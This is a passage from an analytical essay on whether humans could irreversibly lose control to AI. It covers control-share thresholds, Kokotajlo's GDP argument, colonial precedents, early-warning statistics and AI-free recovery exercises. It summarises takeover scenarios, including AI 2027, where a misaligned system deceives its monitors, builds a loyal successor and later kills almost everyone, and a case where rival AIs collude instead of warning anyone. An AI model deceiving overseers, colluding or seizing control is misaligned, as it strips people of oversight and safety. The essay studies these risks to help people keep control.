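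Ecologists have a similar problem with carrying capacity, the largest population or level of activity that an environment can support. Textbooks often treat it as a constant. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) uses the viability kernel to redefine it as the largest level of activity that people could sustain over a given period, with given controls and at an acceptable risk. Defined this way, carrying capacity changes with technology and institutions, and a system can be above one threshold but below another. A critical share of human control would probably need to be defined in the same way. A threshold of 40%, for example, would mean little without a date and a list of what people could do.

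Recent models of how people and AI affect each other also have thresholds that move, although these are thresholds in skill or capability, not in shares of control. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes people who explore less for themselves as AI helps them more. Depending on how heavily they use AI, their ability to adapt can have a tipping point below which it collapses. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) finds two stable outcomes only for some parameter values, so there may be no tipping point at all. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reports that its threshold moves when an assumption about what sustains one of the variables is changed. A threshold in an equation is evidence about the world only if something outside the equation supports it. *The enrichment paradox*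 (2026) finds evidence for the rates at which skills decay, but not yet for the critical threshold itself, which it calls a hypothesis.

### What one equation leaves out

The toy model treats control as a single quantity. With two kinds of power, the edge of the kernel is usually a curve, as it is for the lake. A given phosphorus concentration can be safe when little phosphorus is flowing in and hopeless when a lot is. Similarly, 30% of the economy might be enough for people who control all the police and too little for people who control none. Any single critical share of the economy would then be too strict for some societies or too lax for others.

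The model also leaves out chance. At a share of 0.21 with perfect coordination, people are just inside the kernel, but they gain less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Losing two percentage points in one bad year would put them below 0.2 and start a permanent decline. A gain of the same size could rescue a society at 0.19. If the model included chance, each share would give only a probability of recovery.

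A separate difficulty is that the farmers and officials around the lake may disagree about how it works. Alvarez and colleagues therefore look for states that people could keep acceptable under every rival model, and call this set the guaranteed viability kernel. If some experts think $s$ is 0.1 and others think it is 0.3, the guaranteed kernel in the toy model starts at 0.6, which could be much too cautious if the experts who say 0.3 are wrong. People outside the kernel may also be able to change the problem. Alvarez and colleagues mention relaxing the limits, finding stronger controls and altering the lake itself. In the toy model, doubling $k$ to 1 would halve the critical share to 0.1 and bring a society at 0.15 back inside.

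Perhaps the most serious omission is an opponent. Phosphorus doesn't resist when farmers use less fertiliser, but AI systems, or the companies and governments that profit from them, might respond to human countermeasures with countermeasures of their own. Suppose that every increase in coordination provokes some resistance, so that $s$ is $0.1 + 0.2c$ instead of a constant 0.1. The critical share becomes

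$$h^* = \frac{0.1 + 0.2c}{0.5c} = 0.4 + \frac{0.2}{c}$$

Perfect coordination is still the best policy, but it now requires a share of at least 0.6 instead of 0.2. Anyone who measured $s$ while people were doing nothing would have found 0.1 and concluded that a society with a share of 0.3 could recover whenever it chose to try.

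## Can control be lost at a high share, or recovered from a low one?

In the toy model, people could lose control for good while they still held half of it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) gives reasons this could happen while they still held nearly all of it.

Forecasters often use economic growth to judge when advanced AI has arrived. Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if everyone who could profit from it used it. Christiano judges the speed of AI progress by whether the world economy doubles in four years before it first doubles in one. Kokotajlo objects that people most need to forecast the point of no return, which could come while the growth figures still look normal.

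If economic growth looks normal, AI probably hasn't replaced much human work yet. People would still earn most of the income, own nearly all the property and hold the public offices. So if a point of no return came this early, the human share of control would still be high by almost any measure.

### Two abilities and two delays

AI can speed up growth only once somebody has built a system with the right abilities and firms have put it to use. A loss of control also requires certain abilities and takes some time, but the abilities and the time may be different. In symbols, which Kokotajlo doesn't use, the point of no return comes first if

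$$t_P + d_P < t_G + d_G$$

Here $t_G$ is when AI becomes able to speed up growth and $d_G$ is how long it then takes to do so. $t_P$ and $d_P$ are the same quantities for the point of no return. Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in year 1, but firms need six years to build the factories and sell the products. AI that could end human control arrives in year 4 and needs one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in year 5, before growth speeds up in year 7, even though the AI that could transform the economy arrived first.

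Kokotajlo expects the economic delay to be long because companies have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms that have already paid for theirs. Politics and war can move faster. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years, though Kokotajlo grants that many wars take longer. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) adds that productivity growth generally lags behind the technological revolution that causes it. Adopting steam engines, electric dynamos and computers required costly reorganisation, which can reduce output at first.

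### How AI could win before the economy changes

AI could become dangerous while it is still too expensive to transform the economy, which would require it to cost less than the people it replaces in a very large number of jobs. A system that controlled a political faction from behind the scenes could cost a million dollars a day and still be worth the money. In one of Kokotajlo's stories, a government requisitions the country's big computing centres and builds a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. No firm would pay that for work an accountant does for $100 an hour. But the system is unusually good at predicting human behaviour, and it neutralises its opponents long before it is cheap enough to replace accountants.

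Neutralising opponents could be much easier than taking over a government. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the likely opponents of a misaligned system as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the safety method used on the system had failed, the system would only need to support the influential people who already believed it had worked. Many more people worry about AI now, so this route is probably harder than it looked then. Rivalry between AI systems might not help people, because the systems could all benefit from silencing those who want stricter safeguards. Kokotajlo points out that European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

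The best AI might also never reach the market. In a new cold war, the superpowers could keep most of their AI research secret, so that economic growth stayed normal while their military and political abilities improved. In a later addition to the essay, Kokotajlo mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that regulation could keep AI from transforming the economy until AI is powerful enough to get around the rules. Secrecy and regulation would hide how capable AI had become from anyone who relied on growth figures, but they wouldn't themselves take control away from people.

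### Could growth come first?

Kokotajlo concedes that the point of no return might not come before economic growth speeds up noticeably, for example to 9% a year or more worldwide. It might come just as growth speeds up, or years later. His main claim is that people can't use growth to predict when control will be lost, because the two are too loosely connected.

One objection is that AI should speed up growth before it ends human control, because there are many ways to make money and only a few ways to end human control. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large fraction of human tasks, say 30%, and that by then it could probably also do at least one of the things that would cause a point of no return. This suggests only that the two abilities might arrive at about the same time. If they did, whether faster growth or the point of no return came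 first would depend on how long each ability took to have its effect.

Christiano remained unconvinced after the two discussed it. Kokotajlo reports in a later review of the essay that Christiano expects AI products to take much less time to develop than earlier technologies did. Companies could then deploy a system widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it, so the economic delay would be short. Growth is also more likely to come first if "we" means a perfectly coordinated humanity, because its point of no return comes latest.

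The review still supports the essay's argument, and Kokotajlo thinks most of the risk comes from cases where the point of no return arrives first. He agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a better guide than GDP. Investors can bid up a company's shares long before its products change the economy, but they might not know about a secret government project.

### A human government that depends on a misaligned system

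In the ending of *AI 2027* where the people in charge clear Agent-4 of suspicion, humans lose control while their share of control is still very high. Staff at OpenBrain, the company that built Agent-4, find signs that it is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. If two members of the majority had voted the other way, the committee would have stopped using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people.

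In the scenario, by December 2027, cabinet members, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and many of them talk to it for hours every day. The scenario describes this as probably "the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. Yet people still hold every seat in Congress, command the army and own the company that built Agent-5. They could probably switch Agent-5 off if they tried, so it avoids an open coup, but they don't try because they think it is on their side.

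The human share falls later. In the short summary of *AI 2027*, the American government deploys the systems widely because they test well and China is close behind. By the end of 2028, AI-managed factories in the United States and China produce a million robots a month. In 2029, most people either go through the motions of their jobs or live on a generous basic income, and politicians still appear to lead. The AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030, two and a half years after people's last real chance to prevent it.

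AI 2027 is a story, so it isn't evidence that people will lose control this way. It does show that people could, without contradiction, hold nearly all formal power and still be unable to recover control. The plot relies on fairly modest persuasion. AI 2027 claims that the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many important people already want to believe the system is safe. The harder assumption is that a system could deceive its monitors and secretly build a successor that shares its goals.

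*AI 2027* supports Kokotajlo's preferred order less clearly than one might expect, because GDP is already "ballooning" in December 2027, at about the same time as control is lost. Someone watching GDP would know that something big was happening, but would probably take it as good news.

The plot also assumes that one American company is well ahead of the others. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) explores a closer race, in which OpenBrain has two strong rivals only a month behind. More competitors would mean more systems that might expose each other, but in *AI 2027* the leading Chinese system works out what Agent-5 is doing and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone.

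### Output and power in 1700

Kokotajlo cites the European conquest of much of the world as a precedent. He writes that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and pushed around many coastal kingdoms in Africa and Asia. He thinks it was already fairly clear that the West would dominate and that other societies could do little about it, although the world economy was still on much the same path as in antiquity.

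*World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, a table by the economic historian Angus Maddison, broadly supports the claim about growth. It implies that world output grew by about 0.15% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.29% in the sixteenth century and 0.12% in the seventeenth. The rate rose to 0.52% between 1700 and 1820, then to 2.1% between 1870 and 1913. Many of the early numbers are educated guesses.

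One objection to the precedent is that the leading economies were already growing quickly. On Maddison's estimates, British output almost quadrupled between 1500 and 1700, while world output grew by only half. Someone watching Britain could have noticed a change that was not visible in the world total. Kokotajlo takes this objection seriously and has accepted that the precedent supports his view less than he first thought.

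Maddison's estimates also show how output was divided. The percentages below come from dividing each region's output by the world total.

| Share of world output | 1700 | 1820 | 1913 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 24.4% | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| China | 22.3% | 32.9% | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Western Europe | 22.5% | 23.6% | 33.5% | 26.3% |
| Britain (included in Western Europe) | 2.9% | 5.2% | 8.3% | 6.5% |
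| Africa | 6.6% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

(The figures for India before 1950 include what are now Pakistan and Bangladesh, so its share fell somewhat less than the table suggests.)

If Kokotajlo is right about 1700, India passed its point of no return while it produced more than all of Western Europe. Britain, which later ruled India, had less than an eighth of India's output. China's share of the world's output rose to a third by 1820, when its economy was more than six times as large as Britain's, but 22 years later it had lost a war to Britain and had to give up Hong Kong. Part of the explanation is that much of the output of both Asian economies was food that farmers grew and ate, which counted towards the total but couldn't be turned into warships.

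1700 may not have been too late for Asia. Ten years earlier, the English East India Company had lost a war against the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The Company had to pay a fine of 150,000 rupees, and its envoys had to prostrate themselves before the emperor. RealClearBooks' *Asia Had the Upper Hand* (2019) argues that Europeans gained a foothold in Asia only around 1750, and that their conquests depended more on Asian circumstances than on European superiority. The economic historian Philip Hoffman writes in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. In 1800 Europeans and their former colonies held about 35%, so more than half of the expansion was still to come. Hoffman also thinks that another power could have come to dominate the world if conditions had been slightly different.

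The Americas fit Kokotajlo's argument better, because the loss of control there came long before world growth sped up. Spain had defeated the Aztecs by 1521, and on Maddison's figures Mexico's output fell by almost two-thirds during the sixteenth century, mainly because epidemics killed so many people.

Economic share would still be a poor guide to control if we used a later date for India. The Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, when India probably still produced about a fifth of the world's output. Most of the decline in its share came afterwards. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Share of the World’s GDP, 1CE* puts the joint share of China and India at less than 20% in 1900 and less than 9% by the 1970s. India therefore had a smaller share in the 1970s, more than twenty years after independence, than when it lost political control.

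### Recovering from a low share

Africans regained political control without first gaining a large share of the world economy, and largely without gaining one later. In 1950, when European governments ruled most of Africa, the continent produced about 3.6% of the world's output. Africans received even less than that, because foreign companies and settlers owned many of the mines and much of the best land. Nearly all of Africa was independent by 1980, and it produced about 3.1% of the world's output in 1998.

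South Africa's black majority started from an even lower share of formal power. In the 1980s black people made up roughly three-quarters of the population but had no vote in national elections, and the law reserved about 13% of the land for them. In 1994 they voted in the country's first election open to all races, and Nelson Mandela became president. If control is measured by votes, they recovered it from a share of zero.

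These peoples could recover control partly because their rulers needed them. Indians made up most of the soldiers, police and officials who kept British India running, so a mutiny by Indian sailors in 1946 was a serious warning. In South Africa, the mines, farms and factories depended on black workers. After a wave of strikes that began in Durban in 1973, the government legalised black trade unions in 1979, and the unions became an important part of the opposition.

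Foreign pressure helped too. In 1985 foreign banks refused to renew South Africa's loans, and the following year the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. The rulers were also divided. In a 1992 referendum, nearly 69% of white voters voted to continue the negotiations that would end their monopoly on power. In Portugal in 1974, army officers tired of fighting colonial wars overthrew their own government, and by the end of 1975 Portugal's African colonies were independent.

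It's hard to say how much each of these causes mattered, because they usually occurred together. Numbers seem to have been important. In the United States and Australia, settlers came to outnumber Indigenous peoples, and independence gave power to the settlers' descendants. But settlers are also harder to remove than officials who can sail home, so the difference isn't due to numbers alone.

Someone who believes in a critical share could reply that these peoples had a low share only of the kinds of power that didn't decide the outcome. Black South Africans had no votes and few weapons, but they did most of the manual work, and perhaps labour was the form of power that mattered. This defence is reasonable, but it means that nobody could have judged from shares of votes, land or output whether recovery was possible. It also makes recovery look less likely against rulers who don't need human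 workers.

### Too late for which outcome?

The date of the point of no return depends on which outcome people wanted to avoid, so India's independence in 1947 doesn't show that Kokotajlo was wrong about 1700. If the outcome was any period of British rule, it was too late by 1765 at the latest. If it was permanent British rule, India never passed the point of no return. If it was lasting European influence on the world's borders, laws and languages, independence came too late to prevent it, and the point of no return could be earlier than 1700.

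Kokotajlo's test is whether non-Western societies could still change which culture, values and people would dominate the world. A colony's independence is only indirect evidence of this, since a former colony can govern itself in a world that Europeans largely shaped. A permanent loss of control to AI is a different outcome, closer to a colony never becoming independent. If humans regained control after two centuries, the loss would not have been permanent, although many generations would have lived and died without control.

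### Would the same advantages work against AI?

If AI did the work, people would lose the advantage that came from their labour, as in the argument about states that no longer need their citizens. As a result, they would also lose much of the advantage of numbers.

If one country lost control to AI while others kept it, the others could help by imposing sanctions, sending weapons or offering refuge. If the loss were worldwide, no country could provide such help. Competition between AI systems might give people a chance to regain control. The Second World War weakened Britain and France so much that they struggled to hold on to their empires, but for centuries before that, rivalry between European powers had mostly failed to protect the people they conquered.

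Whether the new rulers would be divided depends on who they were. A few people ruling through obedient AI systems might quarrel, grow old or decide that their rule was wrong. Many copies of one AI model might never split. White South Africans also had something to gain from a deal, because the new constitution protected property and many officials kept their jobs for a time. A misaligned AI system would have a similar reason to bargain only if people could still offer it something or threaten it. But an AI system that shared some human values might be easier to persuade than a colonial government.

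The past recoveries are good evidence that people can regain control from rulers who depend on them, but much weaker evidence about rulers who don't.

### What a low share does tell people

Humans could irreversibly lose control while their share is still high, and a low share doesn't by itself make the loss irreversible. In the invented scenario of *AI 2027*, people still hold every office while depending on a system that has already made recovery impossible. Indians and black South Africans recovered after they had lost most formal power. Because these recoveries really happened, the claim that people can recover from a low share is better established, at least when the rulers are human.

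A low share could still be a useful sign of permanent loss without being a threshold for it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a forecaster imagines 100 equally likely futures. In 30 of them the human share falls below a tenth, and people lose control for good in 24 of those. In the other 70 the share stays higher, and people lose control for good in 14. Learning that the share had fallen below a tenth would raise the forecaster's estimate of the chance of permanent loss from 38% to 80%. Yet 14 of the 38 permanent losses, more than a third, happen in futures where the share never falls that low.

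## Could anyone tell that either line was near or had been crossed?

The ice on a pond can bear some definite weight, but a skater can't tell what it is by looking. Drilling a few holes gives a rough idea, and the only conclusive test is to add weight until the ice breaks. Whether a line exists is therefore a separate question from whether anyone could locate it in time. A point of no return or a critical share could be perfectly real and still be invisible to the people approaching it. (If no single date exists, as some critics argue, better data won't reveal one.)

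### What would happen if people tried

Recoverability is hard to observe because it concerns what would happen if people tried to take control back, and they usually don't try. A hospital's backup generator looks the same whether or not it would start. In the story of the ten ministries, parliament kept its legal right to take each ministry back, but it could only have discovered that the right was useless by trying to use it.

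In the toy model, three societies followed the same path but had different points of no return, so no one could have used a record of the human share, however long and accurate, to tell them apart.

An attempt to regain control gives better evidence, but only a successful one is conclusive. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of Poland in 1795. Poles rose against Russian rule in 1830 and again in 1863, and lost both times. Poland became independent again in 1918, though an observer in 1900 could have cited a century of failure as proof that it was gone for good. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that if people haven't regained control by some date, an assessment should report only that and not call the loss permanent.

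### A probability with no natural cut-off

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities, the current level of human influence and the probability that people will keep or restore it. These can't prove that a loss of control is permanent either. The level describes only the present, and the probability is an estimate made with limited information. Someone in 1900 who gave Poland a 5% chance of regaining independence might have been reasoning well, even though Poland later regained it.

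A probability also needs a cut-off before it can serve as a line. Sienicki and Sienicki use an S-shaped curve to illustrate how risk could rise steeply without any threshold:

$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

The chance of recovery could fall along the same curve. Let $u$ be a score that combines everything in people's favour, such as their skills and their control of the police. At scores of 2, 0, −2 and −4, the chance of recovery is about 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. The chance never reaches zero, and it doesn't drop suddenly at any score. The curve is steepest at 50%, but even there, a society with a 45% chance is in nearly the same position as one with 55%. Anyone who wants to draw a line has to decide how small a chance counts as too late.

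The probability of recovery can fall even as the world gets safer. Suppose people lose control in 10 out of 100 possible futures and regain it in 6 of those. A new law then prevents 5 of the temporary losses and 1 of the permanent ones. People now lose control in 4 futures and regain it in 1, so the chance of recovering from a loss has dropped from 60% to 25%, even though permanent losses have fallen from 4 to 3. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend looking at the overall risk of permanent loss as well as at recoverability.

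### Watching how people use AI

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux suggests three trends to watch: how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. He cares more about the direction of these trends than about any single reading, because each act of delegation may be sensible on its own. He and his colleagues were still developing "agency audits" in June 2026, which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making, so there is no record yet of how well the audits work. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making.

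Some figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are similar to Boudreaux's indicators. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

| What Anthropic measured | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | about 9% (experienced users) |
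| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval for its actions | about 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
| Working time that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds | under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The first two rows compare newer users with experienced ones, so only the third shows a change over time. That change affected only the longest turns, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that a fall in approvals is weak evidence of lost control.

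Override rates are ambiguous too. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct.

Suppose an official reviews 1,000 AI recommendations a month, of which 100 are wrong, and overrides 80 of the wrong ones. The system improves until only 10 are wrong, and she overrides 8. Her override rate has dropped from 8% to 0.8%, although she still catches 80% of the errors. A colleague also receives 1,000 recommendations a month, 100 of them wrong, but has stopped reading most of them and overrides only 8. The two officials now have the same override rate, so the rate alone is not enough to tell whether an official is still supervising the system.

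One way to tell real oversight from routine approval is to plant errors and see who notices. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was arguing for an automated check in place of manual approval. People might also take more care with their own projects. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay attention when the question seems worth it.

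More requests for approval could mean less oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests may start to approve them by habit, and may have authority over the result in name only. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

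*Who's in Charge?* covers a wider public, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe cases involved distorted beliefs, for example where the assistant might confirm a delusion, and made up 0.076% of conversations. That would be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

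In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, though a change in who leaves ratings could explain it. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average. If people like the conversations that disempower them, complaints will be a poor warning sign.

The study can't show whether anyone is losing the ability to recover, because it deliberately measures what happens to people in a conversation, not what they are capable of. Someone who lets a chatbot write all their messages to a partner might still be able to write them alone. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants behave in ways that support human agency, which helps when choosing one. But a country could use only high-scoring assistants and still have nobody left who could run the tax office.

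### Early warnings from lakes and beehives

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that work without a detailed understanding of the system. The best-known is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small shocks as it nears some kinds of tipping point.

In the toy model, suppose people hold all the control and coordinate perfectly, and a small shock costs them one percentage point. They regain it at a rate of roughly $kc - s$ per year, the strength of their response minus the competitive advantage of AI. With $k = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$, they regain half of what they lost in just under two years. This takes about three and a half years if $s$ is 0.3, and about 15 if it is 0.45. At 0.5 they can't recover at all. Someone who timed these recoveries could tell that the point of no return was getting closer while people still held 99% of control.

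Researchers can rarely time single recoveries, so they look for traces of slowing in a long series of measurements. If random shocks keep pushing a system away from its resting point and it returns at a rate $\lambda$, then in the simplest model

$$\text{variance} = \frac{b^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{correlation from one year to the next} = e^{-\lambda}$$

where $b$ is the size of the shocks. As $\lambda$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05, the variance becomes eight times as large and the correlation rises from 0.67 to 0.95. The system swings more widely, and each year looks more like the last.

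These signals sometimes come before a real transition. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which ecologists gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until the ecosystem shifted. Both variance and correlation rose beforehand. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found that most early warnings performed well in most of the case studies they reviewed.

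A case study of a known collapse can show that a warning came first, but not how often the same warning appears when nothing happens. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, therefore included stable cases when they tested early warning methods on plankton records from nine lakes. Most indicators did no better than chance. One version of a machine-learning model recognised 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data, but it also gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases without one. If 10 lakes in 100 were about to tip, the model would raise the alarm for about 9 of them and for 72 of the other 90. Only about 11% of the lakes with an alarm would tip, compared with 10% of all lakes, so the alarm would provide almost no information about which lakes would tip. Another version gave far fewer false alarms but missed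 88% of the transitions.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on ten beehives in northern Italy. Five had a mite infestation and collapsed, while five received treatment and survived. A useful indicator should usually be higher in a collapsing hive than in a surviving one, and by chance it would be higher in half of such pairs. The trend in temperature variance was higher in the collapsing hive for 32% of pairs in daily data and 53% in readings taken every 20 minutes. A fall in average temperature was a better indicator, at 57% and 66%, though ten hives are too few for precise figures. In the paper's simulations, reliable signals took more than four years of data to appear, but infested colonies can collapse within one or two.

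There is a similar dispute over the Atlantic currents that carry heat north towards Europe. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023) used these statistics to predict a collapse around the middle of the century. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) applied different methods to the short historical record and found no sign of an imminent collapse. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) found signs of lost stability but cautioned against using them to calculate a date. In simulations for *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025), the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years before the currents stopped.

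Early warning signals can fail even when the data are good. A sudden shock can tip a system that showed no slowing, and *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals although they have no tipping point. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) finds that when a system has several dimensions, the signals may appear only very close to the threshold. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), one system tips another, and sometimes only the first shows them. If job losses could tip a country's politics, for example, the signals might appear in economic data but never in political data.

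Proverbio and colleagues set three requirements for a usable warning, and all of them would be hard to meet in the case of human control. One is that the system can have the right kind of tipping point, and the evidence that human control has one is mixed. Another is that the change is slow. If a new generation of AI tripled its competitive advantage in a few weeks, there would be no gradual approach to detect.

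The measurements must be frequent and track the right thing. The American labour share has more than 300 quarterly readings since 1947, but it is only a proxy for human control. AI might also hide the signal. If AI systems ran supply chains and budgets so well that shocks had little effect, variance would fall even as people grew more dependent on them.

Finally, the signal must distinguish cases that end in collapse from those that don't. Ecologists can check this by comparing lakes, but nobody can compare civilisations that lost control to AI with civilisations that kept it, so the false-alarm rate would be unknown.

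### Running an institution without AI

An organisation can measure its recovery time by switching its AI off. Suppose a tax office does this for 72 hours once a year and records how long the staff take to get the work under control by hand, how many mistakes they make, and how many of them have ever done the job that way. If the staff needed three hours in the first year, seven in the second and twenty in the third, the office would have good evidence, without any statistical analysis, that recovery was slowing. It could also discover problems that a survey would miss, such as that the only person who knows the old procedure is on holiday.

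A pass would show that this office could manage for three days with the staff it had that week. That is better evidence than a written rule that a human is in charge, but the guarantee is limited. Even 20 passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in seven. Staff could also get through three days by putting off difficult cases, and a backlog that is harmless at that point might be disastrous by day 60.

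Government offices might each pass an exercise in working without AI, yet be unable to do so all at once. If each of ten ministries needs 200 retired officials to run by hand, and the country has 600, every ministry can pass its own exercise, but only three could work without AI at the same time. The banks, phone networks and power stations that a ministry relies on would also probably still be using AI during its exercise.

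A shutdown exercise also takes place with everyone's consent. Neither the AI system nor the company that sells it resists, and the staff know the system will be back in a few days. The misaligned system in *AI 2027* would have had good reason to let people pass such a test, because passing would make them trust it more. A government that can do without AI for three days may still be unwilling to give it up permanently, particularly if its rivals keep theirs.

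A full exercise can be dangerous in a hospital or a power station, so some organisations would have to use simulations or switch off one department at a time. These tests are weaker, but they still give staff practice. An organisation that runs yearly recovery tests will probably keep more of its ability to recover than one that never runs them.

A failed exercise wouldn't prove that control was lost for good. A tax office that failed in March could retrain its staff and pass in October. It would be more worrying if the office kept failing because nobody was left who could teach the work, since that would help explain why one way of regaining control was gone.

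## Which framing is the better guide to action?

A speed limit of 30 miles an hour works because drivers know what it is and police can measure it, even though driving doesn't become dangerous at exactly that speed. A point of no return or a control-share threshold might likewise help people act well even if nobody can locate it precisely, or it might mislead them. The two framings have different strengths for deciding when to act, choosing what to protect, writing rules that inspectors can check and getting rivals to cooperate.

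### Deciding when to act

Thinking in terms of a point of no return makes people work backwards from a deadline to when they need to start preparing. Suppose it takes six years to train enough officials to run a country's tax service by hand, and the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 20 years. If training starts today, there is a 70% chance of finishing in time, and each year of delay lowers that chance by five percentage points. The government can therefore see the risk of waiting without knowing the date.

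Thinking about a deadline also favours work that produces results soon. Suppose that, in the same country, a chip-tracking scheme would take two years and, if finished in time, cut the risk of permanent loss by 2 percentage points. A research programme would take ten years and, if finished in time, cut the risk by 3 points. The scheme has a 90% chance of being finished in time, so it cuts the risk by 1.8 points on average. The programme has only a 50% chance, so it cuts the risk by 1.5 points on average. Someone who ignored the deadline would choose the research programme. A deadline is also a reason to keep options open, since a government that postpones an irreversible handover for a year can still make it later.

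Acting early leads to false alarms. Suppose a permanent loss of control would be 50 times as bad as a one-year pause in AI development, and a pause would prevent it. Governments should then pause whenever the chance of a loss that year is above 2%. But if they pause each time the chance is 4%, on average 24 in 25 pauses will prove unnecessary. Even though each pause was a sensible decision, voters who have sat through several false alarms may not support another.

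People who think the point has passed may also give up, which could make a mistaken belief come true. Giving up could be an error even if they were right, because a point of no return applies only to a particular outcome and a particular group. For example, a town that no longer has time to build a flood wall can still evacuate.

A share threshold can help with timing because people can agree on a response in advance. For example, a parliament could decide now that no ministry may hand over more work to AI if fewer than half of its senior staff could do that work themselves. Nobody would then have to win an argument about whether it was too late, and the rule would apply even if the ministers at the time weren't worried.

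People may treat a limit as permission to go right up to it, and a single number doesn't show how risky that is. Suppose experts think the critical share is equally likely to lie anywhere between 30% and 50%, and a government announces the midpoint, 40%, as the limit. A society that lets its share fall to 41% is still within the limit, but it has a 45% chance of already being below the true critical share.

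The point of no return is the better guide to when to act. Humans' share of control can stay high while recovery becomes impossible, and the critical share can change while the measured share stays the same. A deadline at least draws attention to how long a remedy takes.

### Choosing what to protect

A government with ten ministries could meet a 40% target by keeping any four under human control, even if two of those were sport and tourism. To avoid a point of no return, it would instead keep whatever its last workable plan for regaining control required, such as the police and the tax office.

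That advice seems much better, but it has two weaknesses. First, almost anything could be useful in some rescue plan, so every ministry can argue that it is essential. Second, an official who judges each handover separately may approve all of them. If each one reduces the chance of recovery by 3% of its current value, none looks alarming, yet 20 of them reduce it by almost half. A share measure would show the trend. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking who belongs to decisive coalitions over time because no single change in a gradual loss appears catastrophic.

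Their proposal for minimum human participation in high-stakes decisions uses a share to protect legitimacy and reversibility, so the minimum in each area would depend on what those two require there. Suppose a court of appeal has panels of three judges who decide by majority, and the law requires two of them to be human. The two humans can settle any case if they agree, which may be enough for the public to accept the verdicts. But reversibility also requires people who can take over from them. If AI systems do all the work that junior lawyers used to learn from, nobody will be qualified to replace the human judges when they retire, even if every panel has met the minimum until then.

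Moon and Boudreaux recommend recovery tests, which could reveal this problem, and want organisations to maintain the expertise and institutional knowledge needed for recovery. They suggest that bodies such as America's National Institute of Standards and Technology could measure the make-up of coalitions alongside the reliability and security of AI systems. Their proposal uses the share of control to set its rule, and the reason for the rule is to keep recovery possible.

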